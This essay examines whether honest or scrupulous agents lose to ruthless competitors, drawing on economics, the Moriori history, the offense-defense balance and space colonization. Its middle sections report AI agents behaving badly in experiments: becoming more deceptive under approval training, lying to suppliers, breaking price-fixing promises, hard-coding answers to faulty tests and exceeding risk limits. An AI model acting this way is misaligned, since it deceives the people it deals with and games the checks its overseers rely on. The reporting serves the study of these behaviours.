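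Suppose an oasis can launch 1,000 "seeds", or colonizing probes, and one in a hundred survives to settle somewhere new. Each colony then has ten successors. Some colonists could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or fly faster and lose more of them, and still replace themselves. Those who do so pull ahead, and their descendants become the new frontier. Colonists keep giving up successors for speed until, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another, and they are using the oasis's entire surplus to go faster.

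Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations. Under these conditions, a group that saves part of each oasis for later falls behind.

Carlsmith describes the same problem on a larger scale in the ForeCast interview. Suppose that burning a galaxy very inefficiently makes the trip to the next one 1 percent faster. A civilization that cares only about speed will burn it. One that wants the galaxy for something else has to choose between losing the race and destroying what it was racing for. It can't wait and use the galaxy after the race, because the galaxy will be gone. Over 10 billion light-years, a 1 percent advantage gives a lead of about 100 million years, which is far too large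 to attribute to luck.

Sandberg gives physical reasons to doubt that such a bargain exists. If a civilization makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Making half the mass into probes gives 87 percent of light speed, a tenth gives 99.5 percent, and a hundredth gives 99.995 percent. Going from a tenth to a hundredth leaves a tenth as many probes and makes them only half a percent faster, and no rival can go much faster than that. Dust and radiation may keep the top speed lower, but he finds that reaching the highest feasible speed takes only a very small part of the resources within range.

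He identifies two cases in which a civilization might still burn almost anything. It might send vast numbers of probes through a region that destroys most of them. Or rivals that have all reached the speed limit might launch extra probes to raise the chance that one of theirs gets there first.

Hanson and Sandberg also disagree about how much time selection has to act. Hanson's colonists take short hops through many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilization spanning many stars could fairly easily launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, small differences in values have few generations in which to build up. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage. I don't think calculation alone settles the dispute, because it depends on hazards that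 nobody has measured over such distances.

Hanson accepted much of Shulman's argument. He agreed that a group with a large fraction of the initial frontier could end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources, but only if it competed as aggressively as everyone else and used an oasis only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

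Selection may even favour the Eudaimonians behind the frontier, as Hanson explained in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). Colonists can occasionally leave a tiny fraction of their resources for settlers without losing much speed, so selection against doing so is weak. Those settlers can then fill the abandoned oases around them. A group's eventual share of a region depends on its share of the frontier multiplied by how often it left settlers behind. If the Eudaimonians make up only 20 percent of the frontier but leave settlers at one oasis in ten, while their rivals do so at one in a hundred, the Eudaimonians end up with about 71 percent of the region.

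This gives final values that include living somewhere an advantage over a pure desire for speed. It helps a group much less if its scruples keep it from reaching the frontier at all. Hanson is also only modestly confident in the scenario, giving at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

### The gap, the doublings left and the end of growth

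For a scruple that slows growth year after year, the product *pN* gives a quick estimate of the damage. If it is far below 1, the constrained group keeps nearly all its share, and if it is 10, the group keeps almost nothing. Much of the damage may occur before anyone leaves the solar system. A constraint that slows growth by 10 percent leaves its holders with an 11 percent share after the 30 doublings needed to capture the Sun's full output. At 3 percent growth, those doublings would take about 700 years. If the economy doubled every year, they would take 30 years, and the final share would be the same but there would be far less time to respond.

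If each side has its own territory and growth ends because technology can improve no further, the slower side eventually catches up. Forethought makes this point about countries, and adds that a leader could prevent it by claiming the resources of space while still ahead, which would make its larger share permanent. A constrained group may therefore lose more by reaching the last unclaimed resources late than by growing slowly on land it already holds.

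Selection can also continue after growth ends. Carlsmith says in the ForeCast interview that if competition really ends, only the selection that has already happened matters, but that some pessimists expect competition wherever variation and selection remain, even within a civilization that has nowhere left to expand. Resources can still pass between groups through sales, debts, persuasion or force. If a constrained group starts with half of a fixed total and loses 1 percent of its holdings to its rivals each year, it has 18 percent of the total after a century and about 0.3 percent after five centuries.

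## Do honest agents lose to liars?

How much money a seller loses by being honest depends on how many other sellers are lying. A liar makes money because buyers expect the truth, and they expect it only while most sellers tell it.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how bad goods can drive out good ones. A used-car buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

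Suppose a product sells for 6. An honest seller spends 4 making it and earns 2. A liar spends 1 on a worthless fake and says it is genuine. A buyer who spots the fake gets a refund, so if buyers spot a fraction *q* of fakes, the liar earns on average

6(1 − *q*) − 1 = 5 − 6*q*.

If buyers never spot a fake, the liar earns 5 per sale, two and a half times as much as the honest seller. If they spot a quarter of fakes, the liar earns 3.50. The two sellers earn the same when buyers spot half, and beyond that the honest seller earns more. In general, the liar earns more as long as *q*, the share of fakes that buyers spot, is below the saving from making a fake divided by the price, which here is 3/6. Fines lower this threshold. If a liar has to pay a fine of 6 on top of the refund, the honest seller earns more once buyers spot more than a quarter of fakes.

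This assumes that buyers keep paying 6 however many fakes they meet. Suppose they can't spot fakes before paying, and a genuine product is worth 8 to them and a fake is worth nothing. If a fraction *f* of the products on sale are fake, the average product is worth 8(1 − *f*). Buyers will pay 6 until a quarter of the products are fake. Beyond that the price falls, reaching 4 when half are fake, which only just covers an honest seller's costs. If fakes become any more common, honest sellers leave. Buyers then realize that everything still on sale is fake, and the liars can't sell anything either.

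So lying is profitable only while most sellers are honest, but liars keep the profits they made before the market collapsed. A liar who makes 100 sales at a profit of 5 before the collapse has 500, while an honest competitor with as many sales has at most 200. Liars who have to stay in this market would be better off if a rule bound everyone to honesty, because they could then make the genuine product and earn 2 a sale indefinitely. Lying here is therefore a harmful race, though a liar who can move to another market where buyers are still trusting doesn't have this reason to want the rule.

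### When lies fool nobody

Honest sellers can lose money even if buyers see through every lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models an informed sender who wants to make a favourable impression, but for whom a bigger lie means a guiltier conscience, more effort to fake evidence or a higher expected penalty. Most senders exaggerate, and listeners correct for it, so they would discount an honest claim too. Senders with the best news bunch together near the top of the scale because they have no room left to exaggerate. The stronger the deterrents to lying, the less senders exaggerate and the more listeners learn.

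A simplified version shows what happens to a seller who refuses to exaggerate. Suppose buyers pay a price equal to the quality they infer from the seller's claim, and a seller of quality *t* who claims *m* bears a lying cost of (*k*/2)(*m* − *t*)². Away from the ends of the scale, a small increase in the claim raises the price by about the same amount, while the lying cost rises at a rate of *k*(*m* − *t*). The seller therefore exaggerates by 1/*k*, the point at which *k*(*m* − *t*) = 1.

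If the penalty parameter *k* is 1, sellers overstate quality by one point and buyers subtract one. A seller whose product deserves a 7 claims 8 and gets paid 7. An honest seller with the same product says 7, and buyers take it for a 6. The exaggeration doesn't fool buyers, but the honest seller still earns 1 less than the liar. If lying costs money, such as the price of faked test results, that expense cancels half of the liar's advantage. If the only penalty is a guilty conscience, the liar keeps the whole material advantage. Raising *k* to 4 cuts the exaggeration to a quarter of a point, so stronger penalties for lying also shrink the honest seller's handicap.

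### An audience that cannot check

Researchers can use AI agents to run contests of this kind thousands of times. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 members of the public and chose between the messages, and the researchers trained the two models on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. They then had each trained model compete against its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other harms.

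| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained original | Deceptive messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

*Results of training with text feedback. "Deceptive" means misrepresenting the product in sales, and disinformation in the other two tasks.*

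Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The abstract is more dramatic, but it mismatches some figures. For instance, it pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

The results are good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest, but much weaker evidence that the lies won the contests. Only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product. Even if each of these won a contest that an honest pitch would have lost, lies would account for less than half of the model's 5.9-point gain. Qwen became more deceptive in sales and gained almost nothing, while Llama became more truthful on social media and still won more often. Human shoppers also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of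 925 comparisons, but most of those pitches were presumably honest too.

The audience could not punish a lie, because it read two messages, picked one and never received the product. In terms of the market for fakes, *q* was zero and every seller left after one sale. Those are the best possible conditions for liars, yet detectable lies accounted for less than half of the improvement in sales.

### When breaking the rule is a bad bet

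In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models competed as investors on a simulated version of Reddit. In each round, they read about a real event, chose a meme and picked a community to post it in. They earned "karma", which stands for upvotes. Some memes were harmful, meaning that they used slurs, mocked people for a disability or their ethnicity, presented invented claims about public figures as fact, or advocated violence. The contest therefore tested scruples about cruelty as well as lying. The agents knew that an offensive post had a 30 percent chance of removal and that removal carried a penalty.

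In the tournament, all ten models competed at once and could see the standings. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22 or 23 percent of their picks, took the top three places. Qwen3-235B won with 74,309 karma, followed by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Gemma 3 models, which chose harmful memes about nine times in ten, came last with 39,939 and 32,465. The top three ended with 39 percent of all the karma, compared with 30 percent if it had been shared equally, and the bottom two with 13 percent, compared with 20. The pattern was less consistent in the middle of the table, where Mistral Large made harmful picks half the time but came fourth, ahead of two models that did so 29 percent of the time.

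The designers set payoffs that made harmful memes a poor choice. If *b* is a meme's basic appeal, a post in the right community earns 6*b*, while a removed harmful post loses 4*b*. Harmful posts have a 30 percent chance of removal, so a harmful meme earns on average 0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*, half as much as a harmless meme with the same appeal. Harmful memes had slightly more appeal on average, but Sakib and colleagues calculate that they become competitive only if the chance of removal is below about 9 percent. At 30 percent, more than three times that threshold, the best harmful meme was worse than the best funny one in every event they used.

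The winners were also stronger models, and weak models may post harmful memes because they misunderstand them. One Gemma model described an event unrelated to the article it had just read. To estimate how much karma the models lost through harmful picks, the researchers replaced the result of each one with the model's own average from high-quality funny memes. Nine of the ten models would have earned more. Gemma3-27B would have gained 25,048 karma, enough for fourth place if the other scores had stayed the same. It would still have finished about 17,000 behind the winner, so harmful picks explain much of the gap but not all.

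Agents chose harmful memes more often when threatened with elimination, although avoiding those memes would have improved their chances of survival. When each model played alone, a prompt containing this threat increased harmful picks in all ten models, by an average of 15 percentage points. In a controlled follow-up with three models, demanding more karma had no such effect, but adding a rule that eliminated agents whose karma fell too low raised harmful picks from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, even when the rule was worded calmly.

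Raising the stated chance of removal to 50 percent did not reduce harmful picks either. This suggests that penalties may not reform dishonest agents, but they can still protect honest agents' share, because an agent that keeps making losing bets has less to invest each time.

### Running a business alone

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test gives agents more ways to profit from dishonesty. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Each run starts with $500, and the score is the average final balance over five runs. In a separate version, Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Arena is therefore needed to test whether liars beat honest rivals, since the solo version can only show whether lying to suppliers and customers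 is profitable.

Press reports often confuse solo runs with runs that include other agents. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says the model set a record while breaking truces, but the record came from solo runs, where there were no other agents to make truces with.

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a solo record of $8,017.59 in February 2026, well above Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478.16. Andon Labs also caught Opus 4.6 lying to suppliers and customers. Inc. describes a case in which the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. Unpaid refunds of that size can't explain the record, because Opus 4.6 would have had to withhold more than 700 of them, about two a day, to account for its lead over Gemini.

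Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in some runs. Opus 4.8 also scored much lower than earlier Opus models, which may suggest that honesty is a handicap but doesn't prove it.

Most of the mistakes that Andon Labs describes have little to do with scruples. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. At its highest reasoning setting, it produced so much text that it had to keep condensing its notes, and it probably lost information as a result. A lower setting raised its score considerably, but not to the level of Opus 4.7.

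Bargaining is harder to classify. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that may be skill, but Andon Labs has seen several Claude models invent competing offers to get a better deal. If a drink sells for $2.15, buying it for 75 cents instead of $1.50 raises the profit from 65 cents to $1.40. If Opus 4.7 needed lies to get those prices, honesty would be a large handicap in this business, but if it mainly shopped around and refused bad offers, an honest agent could do the same.

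Anthropic also trained Opus 4.8 without the part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, because it found that this part had contributed to dishonesty. An Andon Labs co-founder said in a post listed by Backlist that this omission explained Opus 4.8's lower score. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 markedly more honest as an agent than Opus 4.7, but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

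Instilling a scruple can therefore weaken an agent a lot, even if following the scruple would handicap it little. A developer that cannot teach bargaining without also teaching deceit has to choose between a capable liar and an honest agent that is easy to cheat. This handicap comes from the training method and would disappear if somebody found a way to teach bargaining separately from deceit.

Opus 4.8 is also an imperfect example of a constrained agent. Andon Labs noticed that when it refused to engage in misconduct, it usually seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment will stop behaving well when it no longer expects to be punished.

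Liars hold the records, but lying doesn't guarantee a high score. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers and seeking power over competitors, but scored below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,181.87 in solo runs, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

### Broken promises between rivals

In Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The loss to GPT-5.5 is not a clear case of a liar beating an honest agent, because Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 showed the least misconduct of the three models it tested together over five runs in June. Fable 5 was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted any. Fable 5 finished behind both of them.

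An agent may lose little profit by refusing to join a cartel. Arena customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine, so when two sellers agree to charge more, a third can undercut them and take their customers. Undercutting is then the most profitable choice, and a scruple against price-fixing doesn't rule it out. Five runs are too few to show that this is why GPT-5.5 did well, but the same reasoning applies in any market where outsiders can undercut a cartel.

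TechFeed reports that in the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 about $3,200. Sol had proposed that all three charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Suppose customers want 90 bottles and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers keep the agreement, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. By charging one cent less, Sol could sell all 90 and make $57.60. This works only while the others believe the promise and keep to it.

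An agent that will not lie can't make that promise and then break it, but it can still decline the deal and charge $2.14 openly. It gives up the chance to persuade its rivals to set a high price first, though a rival that has seen a few broken promises won't be persuaded anyway.

Breaking more promises did not produce a higher score. Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. That round supports the view that agents who keep their word lose to those who don't, but Kimi K3 may have suffered because it kept trusting rivals who no longer deserved it. Honesty doesn't require such trust, since an agent can tell everyone the truth and still check whether its rivals have changed their prices.

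Andon Labs instructs the models to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance, and the models often realize they are in a simulation. An honest person may bluff at poker, so some of these lies may be weak evidence of how a model would treat real customers, but they can still show how much deception earns in the simulation.

### Honest agents who join in

Honesty can also disappear from a population without honest agents losing anything to liars. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, while a cheat could write code that recognized the faulty test and returned the expected answer.

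Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a dishonest submission marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Agents who cheated gained no money or computing power, only the word "accepted", and honest agents did not go out of business.

The AI agents needed even less encouragement than the young people in Adeimantus's speech, who at least expected to gain from injustice. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated anyway. This may be partly because the record showed them how to cheat, since a working cheat is useful information even if it was rejected.

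Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, with one cheat planted in each network and no labels on any submission. The proportion of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the proportion reached only 12 percent. In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

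It is less clear how long the conversion lasts. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents who had started with an empty record. Fresh agents who took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

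Most of these agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so an agent can hold to a firm rule even when others cheat, at least on this task. But Vaid mentions another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude models are not reliably more resistant than GPT models.

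### Why the results conflict

The experiments put agents in very different positions.

| Experiment | Who judges | What happens to offenders | Length | Why agents misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | A simulated audience that cannot check claims | Nothing | One message | Training on winning messages |
| Sakib and colleagues | A fixed scoring rule | 30% chance of removal and a penalty | Many rounds | Belief that harmful posts pay, and fear of elimination |
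| Andon Labs | Simulated customers and suppliers, plus rivals in Arena | Rivals can retaliate, but many lies go unpunished | One simulated year | Orders to make money, and habits from earlier training |
| Vaid | A faulty automatic test | Usually approval | One to five rounds | A teammate's example |

El and Zou's liars won because nobody could catch them, whereas the losers in the meme tournament lost because moderators removed enough harmful memes to make them a bad investment. If El and Zou had let customers return misdescribed products, or if Sakib and colleagues had cut the removal rate to 2 percent, each study's result might have been closer to the other's.

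Lying works less well in longer interactions because others learn whom not to trust. A buyer who sees only one message has no chance to learn from the lie in it, but a competitor in Arena can remember a broken agreement for the rest of the year. An agent that lies in the last week of that year, however, faces no later consequences. Reputation systems and warranties can penalize dishonesty for longer.

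El and Zou's training method reinforced whatever won, which also reinforced dishonesty. The other researchers put already trained models in tempting situations, where misconduct can be common without being profitable. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models economic jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. Given a performance target and no request to break any rule, the models broke a rule in 10 to 30 percent of the decisions they carried out. All eight refused every time a client explicitly asked them to exceed a limit on risky holdings, but when given only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90 percent of cases. The study did not measure whether breaking rules earned the models more.

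None of these experiments separates the effect of scruples from that of general ability. The best meme investors were more capable and better behaved, while Opus 4.8 was better behaved but worse at business. Comparing different models will keep producing such contradictions, because their ability varies at least as much as their honesty. A cleaner test would put copies of one model into the same market, forbid half of them to lie and enforce the ban, then vary how many lies the customers catch. The copies would have the same skills, so any difference in their profits would come from the ban.

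## What does it cost to refuse to attack, or to seize what nobody owns?

Strict pacifists may not use force even against an invader, so they depend on their neighbours' goodwill or distance. A state that only refuses to start wars can still build walls, train soldiers and shoot back, so attacking it can bring heavy losses.

### The Moriori and Nunuku's law

The Moriori are the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, nearly 800 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. As Davis and Solomon recount in the encyclopedia Te Ara, a chief called Nunuku-whenua ended a war between the islands' tribes by forbidding killing for ever, and added the curse "May your bowels rot the day you disobey". Moriori largely kept the law and ostracised those who broke it, according to the history they agreed with the Crown in the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020). For centuries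 the law put them at little disadvantage, because no invaders came.

In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship. Moriori fed them and nursed the sick. The newcomers then began to take the land, and killed a few Moriori who resisted. About 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. Many accounts date the meeting to 1835, but according to the deed it took place in early 1836. The younger men wanted to fight, and pointed out that Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. After three days the council decided to offer peace and share the land.

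The invaders attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages. They killed about 300 people, roughly a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori remained in 1862. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, Moriori killed no Māori.

The law seemed harmless until the year it proved ruinous, and it also seems to have attracted the attack. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles such settlements, notes that the invaders chose the islands partly because they believed Moriori would offer little resistance. In the game of chicken, a driver gains when his opponent knows that he cannot swerve, but here the invaders' belief that Moriori would not fight made them bolder. Yet the invaders also appear to have mistaken the council for a preparation for war and struck first. If so, Moriori gave up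 the use of force without convincing their enemies that they had done so.

It is much harder to say how Moriori would have fared if they had fought. The newcomers had muskets and recent experience of war, while no living Moriori had fought in one. The first killings also account for only about a fifth of the recorded deaths. European diseases caused many of the others, and epidemics killed Māori on the islands too. But the invaders forbade Moriori to marry or have children, which prevented the population from recovering from disease as it otherwise might have.

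This is a single case, and people remember it because it ended so badly. Peaceful peoples whom nobody invaded leave no comparable story. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, who represent Ngāti Mutunga on the islands, also questioned the accuracy of the official history. In its report on the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, a committee replied that the summary accurately gave the facts agreed between Moriori and the Crown, but that agreement did not include Ngāti Mutunga. The disaster is evidence only about pacifism, because a rule against starting wars would have let the younger men fight.

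### The offense-defense balance

The danger of waiting to be attacked depends on how hard it is to attack. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis split this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. Later writers mostly reserve the term "offense-defense balance" for the first question. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

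Call that ratio *k*. Suppose a state has wealth of 1 and spends a fraction *f* of it on defense. An attacker must then spend *kf* to win, and gains the remaining 1 − *f*. The attack stops paying when

*kf* ≥ 1 − *f*, or *f* ≥ 1/(1 + *k*).

A state that spends 10 percent of its wealth on defense is safe from anyone attacking for profit if the attacker has to spend nine times as much as the defender to win. If a dollar of attack cancels a dollar of defense, the state has to spend 50 percent. These figures assume that war leaves the prize undamaged. If fighting would destroy half of it, the 50 percent figure falls to 33 percent.

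Scrupulous and ruthless states both have to spend on defense, since each has neighbours who might attack. The scruple itself only makes its holder forgo the gains from conquest. Suppose *k* is 9 and a neighbour spends only 5 percent on defense. A conqueror spends 0.45 to take 0.95, a profit of 0.5. With eight such neighbours, a ruthless state that began with 1 could end with 5, while its scrupulous rival still has 1. If all eight had spent 10 percent, conquest would have earned nothing, so the scrupulous state would have lost nothing by refusing. A rule against conquest is therefore a large handicap among weak states, but the handicap nearly disappears when they are well armed.

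The profit on an attack doesn't depend on how rich the attacker is, so spending 10 percent would still deter the enlarged rival if it wanted only profit. But an expansion maximizer may attack even at a loss. To stop it, a state must spend enough to make conquest unaffordable, which is *W*/*k*, where *W* is everything the attacker can spend. Against a rival of equal wealth this is 11 percent at *k* = 9. Against one five times richer it is 56 percent, and against one nine times richer no budget is large enough. So the conquests a scrupulous state leaves to others can later threaten its survival, even if it never wanted the land.

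Jervis also asked about striking first, which can raise what a state that refuses to do so must spend on defense. If a surprise attack destroys half of a state's defenses, an effective *k* of 9 falls to 4.5, and the state must spend 18 percent of its wealth on safety instead of 10. A ruthless state faces the same danger but can remove it by attacking first. A state with a rule against starting wars can do this only if the rule allows it to preempt an imminent attack, and a state that wants a war can usually claim to be doing that.

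### Why the balance changes as armies grow

The ratio *k* can vary. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides multiply their forces and nothing else changes. They model a front with several points where an attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates as many troops as it can at a few points.

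In their illustrative case, the defender has ten points to cover, the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through, and neither side can fit more than one unit of force at a point. With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point, and the attacker gets 0.8 of a unit past the line. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, so the attacker can outnumber it by at most two to one, and nothing gets through. Growth in both forces therefore helps the attacker at first, but helps the defender once it has enough force to fill the gaps in its line.

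Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to find 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25, and if each finds 90, it falls back to 9. They argue that defense against drone swarms may follow the pattern too, but missile defense probably doesn't.

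The models are deliberately simple, but Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same mechanism in real campaigns. They think France would plausibly have fared better in 1940 if both sides had committed twice the resources, since cost was one reason France never extended the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border. They also argue that the 1944 Normandy landings could have gone worse for the Allies at either much higher or much lower force levels. The models suggest that an agent that will not attack might be safe at both the present level of armament and a far higher one, but lose everything in between, so an arms build-up driven by cheap robots or automated hacking could be most dangerous for it partway through.

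*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also finds that conditions are worst in the middle, but for a different reason. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When offense has a moderate advantage, deterrence requires heavy arming, and any war is large. When offense has a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. That is some consolation for states in general, but much less for a state whose scruples forbid it to start a war, since it can still be the victim of a quick one.

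### Hirshleifer's paradox of power

The calculation with *k* assumes that the resources needed for an attack are fixed and known in advance. In most conflicts, though, both sides choose how hard to fight. In *The Paradox of Power*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) observes that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones under these conditions, because they have more reason to put their resources into fighting. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in force brings a large advantage in spoils.

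In a small example, two sides have resources of 70 and 30, and each divides them between producing and fighting. They pool what they produce and split it in proportion to *Fᵐ*, where *F* is a side's fighting effort and *m* is the decisiveness of conflict. If *m* is 1, each side does best to put 25 into fighting, which is 36 percent of the richer side's resources and 83 percent of the poorer side's. Total output falls from 100 to 50, and each side gets 25. If *m* is 5, the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting and still gets only about 24 percent of the output.

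A poor agent need not become steadily poorer, but the poorer side in the example catches up by taking part of what the richer side produced. An agent that fights only to protect its own output can keep at most the 30 it would have had in peace, minus what it spends on defense. The paradox therefore helps poor agents more if they are willing to plunder, and a wealthy group with scruples should expect a small ruthless rival to be more heavily armed than the rival's wealth suggests.

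*Economics of Conflict*, a 2007 survey by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, reports that a party's share can fall as it becomes more productive, because it then gives up more production when it fights. Longer time horizons can also lead to open conflict where the parties would otherwise have settled, so agents cannot rely on patience to make their rivals peaceful. Hirshleifer's condition about decisiveness therefore matters a great deal. An agent that declines to build up its strength by conquest can survive for a long while if victories are partial and borders move a little at a time, but it may not get another chance if one victory settles everything.

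### Claiming what belongs to nobody

Taking an empty island or an asteroid harms no owner, so a rule against conquest doesn't forbid it. Some moral views still restrict it. John Locke argued in 1689 that people come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others, a condition known as Locke's proviso. Nozick noticed that a strict reading of the proviso rules out every claim to a finite resource. Whoever takes the last plot of land leaves none for others, so he may not take it. That means the person who claimed the plot before it left him nothing he may take, so that claim is forbidden too, and so is every earlier one. Nozick preferred a weaker version, which allows a claim if it leaves others no worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. Even this version forbids someone from taking over the only water hole in a desert and charging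 what he likes.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Governments disagree about whether this allows mining. A 2015 United States law lets citizens own the resources they extract from an asteroid, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and its partners adopted in 2020, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. A party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice. A state that kept to the strictest reading while others mined freely would be in the same position as any other agent whose rivals don't share its constraints.

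The loss from refusing to seize unowned territory rises with *k*, while the loss from refusing conquest falls. A settler who reaches a territory first must spend 1/(1 + *k*) of its value to make attack unprofitable, and keeps the rest.

| Attacker must outspend defender by | Defense needed for safety | Profit forgone by not attacking a neighbour that spends 5% | What the first settler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
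| 1 to 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 80% | 75% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | none | 95% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | none | 99% |

*All figures are percentages of the wealth of the neighbour or territory concerned.*

An early claim is lasting and worth almost the whole territory where defense is strong, but worth little where defense is weak, because the holder must use much of the territory's resources on guards or risk losing it. Where defense is strong, an agent that held back out of fairness can't recover what it passed up, since taking it by force would be wrong and would require a ruinous amount of resources. Suppose two groups each reach 50 of 100 empty star systems first. If one leaves half of its 50 for latecomers and the other promptly settles those too, the first group has 25 systems and the second has 75, and strong defenses keep it that way. A group that followed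 the strict reading of Locke's proviso would have no systems at all.

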